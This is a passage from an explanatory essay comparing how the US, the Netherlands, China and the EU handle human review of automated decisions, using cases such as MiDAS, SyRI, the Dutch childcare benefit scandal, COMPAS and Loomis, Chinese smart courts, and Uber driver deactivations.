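Michigan's reforms do not apply to federal agencies, which follow the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It replaced a Biden administration memorandum but kept many of its requirements, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

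The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights or access to public services. The memorandum presumes that AI used to detect benefit fraud or impose penalties on claimants is high-impact. Agencies must test such a system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also, "when appropriate", give those affected timely human review and a chance to appeal, and may use an existing appeals process for this. The Biden memorandum also told agencies to let people opt out of some AI decisions in favour of a human where practicable, but its replacement dropped this requirement.

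M-25-21 would probably not have helped the people MiDAS accused. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as MiDAS's logic trees. It also does not cover state agencies, which run unemployment insurance. Claimants could not sue even a federal agency under the memorandum, because it gives the public no rights.

The memorandum was still in force in autumn 2026. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, applied it to recruitment that August. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, the guidance still counts AI output as a principal basis for a decision if an official merely ratifies it without checking the underlying record. This is a good definition of nominal review, and quite close to the European regulators' reading of "solely". But it has a similar weakness, because when an official does review the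 record, the system generally leaves the high-impact category and the requirements for testing and monitoring no longer apply.

Agencies have an incentive to read the high-impact category narrowly. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, says that agencies often treat a tool as low-impact because it does not make the decision itself, even when it can strongly affect the outcome. Several agencies also missed the 3 April 2026 deadline to meet the requirements or stop using the systems concerned. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the State Department's updated list included no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact systems.

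The Department of Homeland Security bars its staff from denying government benefits solely on the basis of AI output. A directive revised in 2026 allows its chief AI officer to waive this and other prohibitions where the law and government-wide policy permit (MeriTalk, *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*). Staffing may be a bigger obstacle to human review than waivers. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture, which oversees food assistance, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

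### A Dutch court strikes down SyRI

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI ("system risk indication") from 2015 to 2020 to look for benefit and tax fraud. It linked data that different public bodies held about people and compared them with a secret risk model. SyRI was close to what the French had feared from SAFARI, but it also flagged individuals as suspicious. Officials examined the results before anyone took action, and a "risk report" could lead to an investigation but did not by itself cut a benefit or impose a fine.

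Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government had disclosed so little about the model and provided so few checks that nobody could verify whether the intrusion was proportionate.

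The court also worried that SyRI might discriminate by income or migration background, because the government had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. It did not find that SyRI had actually discriminated, which would have been hard to establish while the model remained secret. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, therefore overstates the ruling by writing that the Netherlands discontinued SyRI because of discriminatory practices.

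The court thought that a risk report could significantly affect the person concerned, but left open whether it was a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The state therefore could not defend SyRI on the ground that officials reviewed its results. The claimants also did not have to identify anyone SyRI had wrongly flagged. They won a declaration that the legislation had no binding force, but received no money.

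### Why officials did not protect Dutch families

By the time of the SyRI judgment, the Dutch tax authority had already ruined thousands of families in a different programme, which paid part of the cost of childcare. The authority paid the benefit in advance and reclaimed it if a family turned out not to qualify. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, partly on the basis of whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Employees then examined the highest-scoring applications. Amnesty International investigated the model in 2021 and found that these employees received no information about why an application had scored highly.

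An employee in that position cannot check the computer's reason for flagging a file and dismiss it. If a mother's score was high partly because she was not Dutch, the employee could not know this and could only search the file for something wrong. The file might contain contracts, invoices and records of hours for several years, so there was a fair chance something would be missing. Levitina points out that reviewers may lack access to information about how a system works, and that the person affected cannot influence the quality of the review.

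The tax authority's reading of the law then turned minor faults into large debts. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. A family that had received €15,000 but could not document €300 of its own contribution might have to repay all €15,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this approach until October 2019. Officials who thought the result absurd had little power to change it.

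The tax authority also stopped payments and asked for more evidence, but did not always tell parents what was missing. If it decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it usually refused her an ordinary repayment plan. Some families lost their homes or went bankrupt.

The model was only one cause of the scandal. Investigators also targeted all the parents who used certain childcare agencies they suspected of fraud, and these parents could lose their benefits without a high score. Many of them had a migrant background. A more accurate model would not have helped them, because the people who chose the targets were prejudiced or careless and the repayment rule was harsh.

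In both Michigan and the Netherlands, the people in the process could add nothing to what the software had already done. Michigan's staff applied the logic trees, while Dutch officials did not know why people were under suspicion and could not soften the consequences. A reviewer protects people only if she can find what the system missed and has the power to act on it.

A parliamentary inquiry called the treatment of the parents an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month. It had already promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and tens of thousands were later recognised. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. Article 22 would have been a weak basis for the parents' complaints, because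 officials had made the final decisions.

### Du Baoliang and 105 traffic fines

Du Baoliang, a vegetable seller who drove a small truck in Beijing, checked his traffic record in May 2005 and learned that cameras had caught him 105 times on the same street. He had driven past the same no-entry sign almost every day since the previous July. At 100 yuan each, the fines totalled 10,500 yuan, a very large sum for a street trader. No one had told him about the first fine, so he had kept repeating the offence.

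Du paid and then sued the district's traffic police. His lawyers argued that the sign did not meet the official standard and that the police should have informed him promptly. The police corrected the penalties through an internal supervision procedure, and Du withdrew the case in July 2005, so no court ruled on these arguments. The case received wide publicity, and Beijing's traffic authorities promised to notify drivers sooner.

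Du admitted driving past the sign. His complaint differs from Bauserman's because the outcome could be unfair even if every camera record was accurate. A police officer at the junction would have stopped him on the first day.

The legislature dealt with such problems in the revised Administrative Penalty Law, which took effect on 15 July 2021. Article 41 covers electronic monitoring equipment that authorities use to collect evidence of offences, and requires the following:

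- the equipment must pass a legal and technical review, meet official standards, stand in a reasonable place with clear signs, and have its location published;
- the records must be true, clear, complete and accurate, and the authority must check them before using them as evidence;
- the authority must promptly inform the person of the alleged offence and make it easy for her to look up the record and respond.

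An authority may not use a record as evidence for a penalty unless it has checked and approved the record. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor M-25-21 attaches such a clear consequence to a missing review. Article 41 also requires the authority to examine the whole installation. In early 2021 Chinese newspapers reported that cameras at one motorway junction in Foshan had recorded about 620,000 violations in a year, which suggests that something was wrong with the road layout or its markings. Checking the photographs one at a time would not have revealed such a problem.

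However, the article does not require a person to do the checking or specify how careful the check must be. An agency could try to comply by having a second program screen the images. Even a quick look by a person would sometimes help. In 2018, for example, cameras in Ningbo detected the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu's face in an advertisement on a passing bus and publicly displayed her as a jaywalker.

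A driver who disputes a fine can ask the police to reconsider it or a higher authority to review it, and can sue in an administrative court. She can do all of this without relying on the right to refuse in Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law.

### China has no general rule for automated administration

Article 41 covers only one way of collecting evidence, and no Chinese statute explicitly regulates automated decisions by the state in general. Wang, the Peking University law professor who noted the missing definition of automated administrative decisions, reports that Chinese law has no general legal basis for them either. Lawyers generally assume that agencies may automate part of their work, and many agencies already do.

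Wang derives some limits on the government's automated decisions from two provisions of the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 33 applies the law to state bodies except where the law has a special rule for them. Because it has no special rule on automated decisions, Wang argues that Article 24's duties of transparency and fairness should bind the government as well as companies, and that citizens should have the right to refuse. This is a convincing reading of the text, but no court has tested it.

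According to Wang, no citizen has ever sued the Chinese government over an automated administrative decision. Wang probably does not count lawsuits like Du's, which concern fines where a camera supplied the evidence and the police formally imposed the penalty. Without a legal definition of an automated administrative decision, it is difficult to know which cases to count.

The best-known Chinese scandal involved officials who abused an automated system. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a health code on each person's phone turned red, yellow or green according to the risk of infection, and people with a red code could not travel. In 2022 officials in Henan province turned people's codes red to stop them from protesting over a banking fraud. Investigators for the city of Zhengzhou later counted 1,317 affected depositors, who would have been better off if officials had been unable to override the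 system. Wang reports that only a few low-ranking officials were demoted, and concludes that the data protection law appeared more or less powerless against the state.

### Who could complain, and what they won

The route of complaint affected the result at least as much as the strength of the case.

| System | Who complained, and to whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Claimants, to the agency and then to federal and state courts | Refunds, a review of the findings, and $20 million for about 3,200 people |
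| SyRI | Campaign groups, a union federation and two writers, to a civil court | The legislation lost its force; no compensation |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Parents, to the tax authority and the administrative courts, and later to politicians and the press | Few successes before 2019, then at least €30,000 for each recognised victim |
| Beijing traffic cameras | One driver, to a district court | The police corrected the penalties; no judgment |
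| Henan health codes | Depositors, mainly through public protest online | Disciplinary measures against a few officials |

Only the Dutch stopped a system without proving that it had injured a particular person. This mattered because people whom SyRI flagged might never have learned that they had been flagged. Bauserman's lawsuit, by contrast, depended on the date when the state first took his money. Dutch parents had formal rights to object and appeal throughout, but these achieved little while the courts agreed with the tax authority's interpretation.

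None of these complainants won because a machine had made the decision. The Michigan justices were concerned with property and fair procedure, the Hague court with privacy, and the Dutch politicians with the cruelty of the repayments. Only the later reforms in Michigan and China required someone to check the computer's evidence before a finding could stand. To rely on those reforms, a complainant must first show that nobody checked. Mendyk's lawyers could attempt this only because MiDAS had recorded the word "batch".

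## Sentencing scores in Wisconsin and smart courts in China

The examiners in Michigan and the benefit officials in the Netherlands had little room to depart from what a computer gave them. Judges can reject a recommendation, know the law and have to give reasons, so human decision-makers ought to be most useful in court. Courts in both Wisconsin and China give judges software to inform sentences, but the judge formally decides. Wisconsin judges have to justify using the software, while judges in China may have to justify disagreeing with it.

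### A score in the presentence report

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement let the judge take them into account.

Judge Scott Horne ordered a presentence report on Loomis's background. It came with an assessment by COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe sold to Wisconsin's corrections department. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score, from one to ten, the risks of misconduct before trial, any reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

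Each score compares the defendant with people who have similar histories. According to the corrections department, someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if he has never been violent. The department used COMPAS mainly to plan treatment and supervision. Loomis's presentence report warned that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison.

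Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision after release. The maximum total was 17 and a half years.

### What could Loomis check?

Northpointe treated COMPAS's method of weighing factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that due process entitled him to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not verify a score without knowing how the program had calculated it.

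The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this claim without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices reasoned that Loomis had the same assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, including his 12 previous arrests, so he could correct any mistake. He could also use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong.

This let Loomis challenge the data but not how the program used them. Even if the record of 12 arrests was accurate, he might have wanted to argue that arrests without a conviction should count for little, but he could not know how much they had counted. A refused borrower in the United States is better off in this respect, because the lender has to tell her the main factors that lowered her credit score.

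Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. He thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men. The justices held that accuracy could justify either use, since men reoffend more often than women and a program that ignored this would misclassify both. They did not decide whether using sex breached equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination, because Loomis had not claimed that it did.

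Wisconsin's highest court set conditions for using COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of the program a "significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and received few answers. The court had also turned down Northpointe's offer to submit a brief, over Abrahamson's objection.

### Considering a score without relying on it

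Under the ruling, a judge may use a COMPAS score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. The judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Even when assessing safe supervision, the judge must not treat the score as the determinative factor, and must state other factors that independently support the sentence.

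These categories overlap. An offender whom a judge considers too dangerous to supervise in the community will normally go to prison, so a score used to assess whether supervision is safe can also influence the decision to imprison. At sentencing, for example, Horne cited the scores as a reason for ruling out probation.

The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to carry these warnings:

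- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and determines scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
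- Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

Loomis's sentence stood because Horne said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and that the scores had only reinforced his view. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it.

A judge's later assurance is poor evidence of what influenced a sentence, because nobody can repeat the hearing without the score. In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that another Wisconsin judge, James Babler, had acknowledged a score's influence. He had sentenced Paul Zilly to two years in prison for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. At a later hearing he said he would probably have given Zilly 18 months without COMPAS, and he reduced the sentence accordingly. Most judges have less reason to be candid, because admitting that a score made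 the difference now means admitting a legal error.

A better test would compare scores and sentences across many cases, much as the European Court of Justice considered how lenders generally use SCHUFA scores. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court set no such benchmark for judges.

### Do warnings change how judges read a number?

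Legal commentators soon objected that the warnings would not make judges more sceptical. A judge who reads that "some studies" have raised questions does not learn how serious the problem is. If the score is eight, she cannot tell whether to treat it as a seven or a three. Legislators and court administrators also press judges to use such tools, which many people regard as more scientific than a judge's intuition.

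Another objection is psychological. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) point to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, even if it is arbitrary. A judge may be anchored while believing she is deciding independently. The warning comes with the number, so it cannot undo the effect of seeing it.

The warning about race is especially hard to act on. ProPublica analysed the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis, replying that a given score meant much the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true when police rearrest a larger share of one group than of the other.

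| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Reoffenders among those rated high risk | 450 of 750 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| Reoffenders among those rated low risk | 50 of 250 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| People who do not reoffend but have a high rating | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

A high rating means a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in either group, but people in Group A who do not reoffend are about four times as likely to have received one as their counterparts in Group B. A judge who knows this still has no obvious way to adjust a defendant's score, because lowering Group A's ratings would make them less accurate. If the police arrest people in Group A more readily for the same conduct, the reoffending figures are also unreliable.

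Judges may also ignore scores rather than follow them too closely. Pruss (2023) interviewed judges and other court staff in Pennsylvania, which had recently adopted a new risk assessment tool, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Their reasons were mostly organisational and had little to do with distrust of technology. A score's influence may therefore depend less on the warnings attached to it than on how a court fits it into its daily work.

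### Later American rulings

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017, so no national rule exists. State courts have mostly followed Wisconsin or avoided the question. In *State v. Gordon* (2018) and *State v. Headley* (2019), the Iowa Supreme Court let sentences stand after judges had considered risk scores. It declined to rule on due process because the defendants had not raised it at sentencing. In *People v. Younglove* (2019), Michigan's Court of Appeals also upheld a sentence in a challenge to COMPAS. Lim and Akdemir conclude from such cases that courts have continued to use COMPAS despite evidence of racial disparity because judges keep their discretion.

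The Kansas Court of Appeals was stricter in *State v. Walls* (2017), holding that a judge violated due process by using a risk assessment to set the conditions of a man's probation while refusing to let him see the questions and answers. The ruling is consistent with *Loomis*, where the defendant lost in large part because he had access to the answers.

Defendants can sometimes learn more about software that helps to convict them. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered that a defendant's experts be given confidential access to the source code of a program that had linked him to a mixture of DNA. Other courts have admitted the same kind of evidence without disclosure of the code. Prosecutors must show that such evidence is reliable before a jury hears it, but the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin, so Loomis could not insist that anyone establish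 the reliability of COMPAS in the same way.

### From similar cases to a supervisor's review

Chinese courts began experimenting with sentencing software in 2006, when a district court in Zibo, Shandong province, introduced a program developed with a technology company. The Supreme People's Court has since promoted "smart courts", which use software for filing, research, drafting and supervising judges. One reason was that caseloads were growing quickly. Another, as Lim and Akdemir note, was that lower courts in poorer regions often lacked judges with a formal legal education. The software gives judges in these courts the same references as judges in Beijing.

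Past judgments do not bind Chinese courts in the way that precedents bind American ones, but the Supreme People's Court wants judges to decide similar cases alike. Faxin 2.0, a platform that it launched in 2020, is built into the system in which judges handle their files. Lim and Akdemir describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. **Case push.** Faxin finds past judgments that resemble the case and shows them to the judge, along with relevant laws and the usual range of damages or sentences.
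2. **Deviation alert.** If the judge's draft differs substantially from the recommendations, the system issues a warning and records it against her account.
3. **Log.** The system records the time of each search and each decision to accept or override a recommendation. This information feeds the displays that managers use to assess performance.
4. **Supervisor's review.** The alert can put the case in a queue for a senior judge.

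Suppose a judge is awarding damages to a cyclist who lost a finger in an accident. On Faxin, the judge finds awards of 60,000 to 90,000 yuan in similar cases. The judge drafts an award of 130,000 yuan because the cyclist is a professional pianist, and the draft triggers an alert. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules, a senior judge who did not hear the case should not simply rewrite the judgment. The senior judge can ask for an explanation and refer some cases, including ones that may conflict with earlier judgments, to a meeting of judges or to the court's adjudication committee. The committee's decision binds the judge who heard the case.

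The pianist receives only the final judgment and its written reasons, so he does not know which earlier cases Faxin selected. If the award falls to 90,000 yuan, he can appeal against the amount, but he cannot object that those cases involved people who did not need all their fingers for work.

Neither side asked for this human review, and the supervisor looks mainly at cases where a judge disagreed with the software. If the judge and the software make the same mistake, there is no alert. CSG's proposal for Michigan, under which examiners needed a manager's approval only to disagree, had the same flaw.

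Alerts can still be useful, since they should flag a judge who takes a bribe to impose a light sentence or one who is much harsher than her colleagues. According to a University of Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice (2025), Jiangsu province's system predicts a sentence from the case file, calculates how far the actual sentence departs from it, and issues a warning when the difference passes a fixed threshold.

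It is hard to say how much these systems change judgments. Sprick, in *AI for China's Courts*, cites a 2023 report that 97 per cent of Chinese courts used case-push systems, 91 per cent used sentencing tools and 98 per cent used generative AI. The last figure probably includes programs that merely fill in standard documents. None of these figures measures how often judges follow a recommendation. Some programs let judges choose the relevant factors from a list, so they may be able to move the predicted sentence closer to the one they already want. Lim and Akdemir acknowledge that judges may align drafts with the system only superficially, and that researchers have not examined this enough.

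### Shanghai's 206 system

The 206 system is named after the date the authorities assigned the project to Shanghai, 6 February 2017. Shanghai's High People's Court worked with the technology company iFlytek to develop it for criminal cases. More than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecution service and the police advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the legal standards the software should apply.

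The system starts working long before a judge sees the case. When the police or prosecutors submit a file, the software checks it against the evidence required for that type of crime and flags anything missing or defective. It transcribes recordings, extracts facts from the documents and looks for contradictions between them. At sentencing, it compares the circumstances with those of past cases and recommends a sentence. It also alerts supervisors when a judge departs from its recommendations.

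The first part of this process could help a defendant. Officials wanted to prevent wrongful convictions, which they attributed to weak or illegal evidence, inadequate examination of evidence and differences among staff. Software that rejects a file without the required forensic report makes it harder for the police to rely on a confession alone. In 2019 a Shanghai police officer said that the system made it impossible for the police to fabricate or omit evidence. This is very unlikely, because a program can detect that a suspect has not signed the record of his interrogation, but not that somebody threatened him into signing it.

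In Shanghai, people and the software check each other. Courts elsewhere, including in Anhui and Guizhou, have adopted similar systems from iFlytek. Lim and Akdemir cite a 2019 Chinese study that found the 206 system had shortened trials by 20 to 30 per cent. Shorter trials are a benefit if the software has already removed bad evidence from the file, but a problem if the defence has less opportunity to challenge what remains.

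### Who answers for the ruling?

The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) bar AI from deciding a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. AI output is for reference only, and the person who makes the decision is responsible for it. Users may also decline to use the courts' AI tools or stop using them at any time.

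The same principle covers the use of AI output in "judicial supervision and management", and a later paragraph supports systems that warn of deviations. AI is therefore supposed to assist the judge's supervisor as well as the judge. The right to stop using a tool does not clearly include a right to switch off these alerts. The opinions do not address whether the parties may see or contest the recommendations, so the pianist could not rely on them to do either.

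In his annual report to the National People's Congress on 9 March 2026, the court's president, Zhang Jun, said that AI must keep an "assistive" role, that its development for trials should be steady and prudent, and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility (Caixin, *Two Sessions*, 2026). Caixin describes this as a red line, though the court had already adopted the main principle in 2022.

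The rule gives judges a reason to be careful, but not necessarily to be independent. A judge who follows a mistaken recommendation may be held responsible years later, if anyone discovers the mistake, while one who departs from a recommendation may have to explain why the same week. Judges' evaluations also depend on how many cases they close and how often higher courts reverse them. Sprick suspects that judges will take comfort in letting AI "share responsibility" for difficult or politically sensitive cases. Lim and Akdemir similarly suggest that officially approved tools protect judges from blame. If they are right, judges' everyday incentives work against the written rule.

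### Language models in Shenzhen

Courts in Shenzhen have gone further and use a large language model to help write judgments. Lim and Akdemir draw on an early case study, Liu and Li's *How Do Judges Use Large Language Models?* (2024), which describes three steps. The judge reaches an initial decision, the model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text and issues the judgment. Liu and Li expect this order to last even as the technology improves, because judges remain accountable for the result.

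With case push, the judge may see a recommendation before forming a view, which risks anchoring her decision. In Shenzhen the judge decides first, so that risk is smaller. But writing reasons also tests a decision, since a judge who cannot justify a result on paper may change her mind. A model that can argue for any result weakens that test. Liu and Li warn that it may amplify judges' errors and biases by reinforcing what they already believe. Their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence, so this risk is plausible but not established.

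As a precaution, Shenzhen's courts had full-time judges help to develop the system, and its designers paid particular attention to hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent facts or sources. The Supreme People's Court introduced its own legal language model, also called Faxin, in November 2024. According to Sprick, its training data include almost 160 million published judgments, and it is marketed as having a "correct political orientation". He also reports that other Chinese models tested on a legal benchmark predicted sentences remarkably well, but did much worse when they had to cite or apply specific articles of law. This is awkward for a reviewing judge, who can quickly look up a citation but has no source against which to check a predicted sentence.

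### Do the same words mean different things?

Courts in China, the United States, Britain and Australia all say that judicial AI should be reliable, unbiased and transparent. Lim and Akdemir argue that this agreement is an illusion. They write that litigants in common-law countries can use these principles to challenge what happens in their own cases, while in China the principles help the authorities supervise the system as a whole.

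Their best example is transparency, since superiors can see in Faxin's log what a judge did with each recommendation, but the parties cannot see the log. The 2022 opinions fit this reading, because they require AI systems to be open to examination by "relevant authoritative entities" and do not mention litigants. Chinese courts publish judgments and broadcast trials online, but the authorities omit or remove controversial rulings, and neither practice reveals what the software recommended.

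Lim and Akdemir's own evidence weakens the American half of their contrast. Loomis could not see how COMPAS worked either. Lim and Akdemir report that American courts generally require information about how well an algorithm performs, not how it reached a particular result, and they criticise this approach when the algorithm predicts behaviour. They are therefore partly comparing what common-law courts promise with what Chinese courts do.

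Loomis knew that the judge had seen his score. He read it himself, called an expert to challenge it and obtained a public ruling on its limits. A Chinese litigant who never hears about a deviation alert cannot do any of this. American defendants can contest the use of the algorithm, though usually not the algorithm itself.

The argument holds up less well for reliability. Lim and Akdemir associate common-law courts with accuracy in the individual case and China with consistent results overall. But COMPAS makes predictions about groups, and the Wisconsin justices allowed its use although nobody had validated it for the state's own population. Lim and Akdemir write that the court considered the statistical evidence of the tool's accuracy sufficient. That overstates the ruling, because the majority expressly declined to endorse any of the studies it cited.

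They argue that common-law courts see discrimination as a wrong to the individual, while Chinese courts see it as a threat to social harmony. They add that Chinese law judges "unreasonable differential treatment" partly by its effect on social order, and cite Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law. This may describe official attitudes correctly, but the article is not good evidence for it, because its ban on unfair prices does not mention social order.

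Lim and Akdemir also ask why common-law judges accept risk scores, which can deprive someone of liberty, yet react with alarm when lawyers submit invented precedents. They answer that judges are protecting their own authority. A score leaves a judge free to decide, whereas fake cases corrupt the body of precedent that judges control. A simpler explanation is that anyone can prove a case does not exist, and the lawyer who cited it is clearly at fault, while it may take years of data to show that a score is wrong. For China, they give weight to the shortage of trained judges, but point out that it cannot explain why officials keep politically sensitive rulings out of the data. That objection is persuasive, because officials who only wanted consistency would have no reason to exclude those rulings.

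### The European rule for courts

Lim and Akdemir leave out continental Europe because, in their view, its courts share the common-law countries' commitment to democracy, separation of powers and individual rights. European law protects judicial independence, but it regulates court software much more directly than American law does. The AI Act classifies as high-risk any AI system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Systems for purely administrative tasks, such as anonymising judgments or assigning staff, are outside the category.

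Under Recital 61 of the Act, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The Chinese opinions of 2022 contain almost the same principle. The recital is not binding by itself, but the high-risk classification is, and it imposes duties on testing, documentation and human oversight on the companies that supply such systems and the courts that use them.

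A program like COMPAS would probably count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act if a European court used it. The Act prohibits using only a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, but a tool that mainly uses criminal records to support a human assessment would normally fall outside that ban. France's 1978 ban on personality profiles in court is stricter.

Under the Act, a system can avoid the high-risk category if it only detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A European court could perhaps use such a system to study last year's sentences. Faxin's deviation alerts would not qualify for this exception, because they reach the judge while she can still change her draft. A system that profiles defendants is always high-risk.

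Europe differs most from China in who may supervise judges. Under the AI Act, the authorities that inspect high-risk systems must not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. They can examine the software but may not ask a judge why she departed from its recommendation. French law goes further. Since 2019, it has been a crime to reuse judges' names from published rulings to evaluate, compare or predict their professional behaviour. In China, by contrast, the High People's Court of Jiangxi province has a platform that compares judges' decisions with those of their peers.

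The Act also gives a person the right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects her. If this right applies to courts as it does to other public bodies, a European defendant could ask what a score contributed to her sentence. She could not demand the formula, but she would be entitled to more than Loomis received. It is less clear what a judge could truthfully tell her, because judges may not know how much a score influenced them.

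## Managing and dismissing workers by algorithm

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign work, set pay and report workers for dismissal. It goes furthest on ride-hailing and delivery apps, where workers may never meet a manager, but warehouses and offices use it too. A company that dismisses a worker often has to explain very little, even when software did all of these things, whereas a judge who consults a score must still explain the sentence in public.

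### What Uber's reviewers did

Four drivers lost their income from Uber when the company closed their accounts, accusing them of fraud. Three of them received messages that did not describe the alleged fraud, and Uber told all four that its decision was final. The App Drivers and Couriers Union, a British trade union, supported them in suing Uber in Amsterdam, where the company has its European base. They argued that Uber had broken Article 22 of the GDPR by dismissing them through software alone.

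Uber replied that people had made the decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, software called ERAF first applied dozens of rules to detect signs of fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then investigated, under protocols that required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output. Both had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found that the human involvement was meaningful.

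On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team, based in Kraków, Poland, had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent, according to WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, *April 2023*. The court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), where one of the drivers' legal advisers practises.

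The remaining driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the driver's account. The court thought this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

Uber described the same software, protocols and two-person rule for all four drivers, so the conversation made the difference. A conversation is an imperfect test of human involvement, because an employee can listen politely and then confirm what the software found, and a careful investigator might clear a driver without telephoning anyone. But a driver can explain a suspicious detour by a closed road missing from Uber's data, and an employee who never asks will not find out. The court was also right to expect evidence from Uber, which had the records. Figures on how many fraud alerts the Kraków team had dismissed would probably have been better evidence than either the protocols or an interview.

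Because of the interview, the remaining driver lost both the Article 22 claim and the claim to an explanation under the GDPR's right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision. The court held that this right applies only when the decision is solely automated. Metikoš (2023), in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, disputes this reading. He argues that the English and French texts allow a wider one, and points out that the Austrian data protection authority granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. His practical objection is stronger than his linguistic one. He argues that a driver dismissed by an employee because of a fraud score needs to know about the score as much as a driver dismissed by software alone.

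The court decided two other cases on the same day. According to the trade news site TaxiPoint, six Uber drivers and three drivers for the ride-hailing company Ola had asked for their data and been refused. The court granted most of the requests, which covered how the companies' software matched drivers with passengers, calculated fares and estimated the probability of fraud. The companies had to disclose the factors the software used and their approximate weights, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. They could not withhold everything as a trade secret. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar position two years later in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

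In October 2023 a Dutch court found that Uber had not fully complied with the earlier ruling to provide the information and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound (2023), the EU agency that studies working conditions.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) traces the case to a complaint that the French human rights league filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that Uber had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings, without any human involvement. It therefore did not have to judge the quality of a human review, as the Court of Appeal had done. Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) reports that Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations. Uber plans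 to appeal the fine, which Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* calls the second-largest under the GDPR so far. If the fine stands, the money will go to the state rather than to the drivers.

### Decisions that a platform must leave to a person

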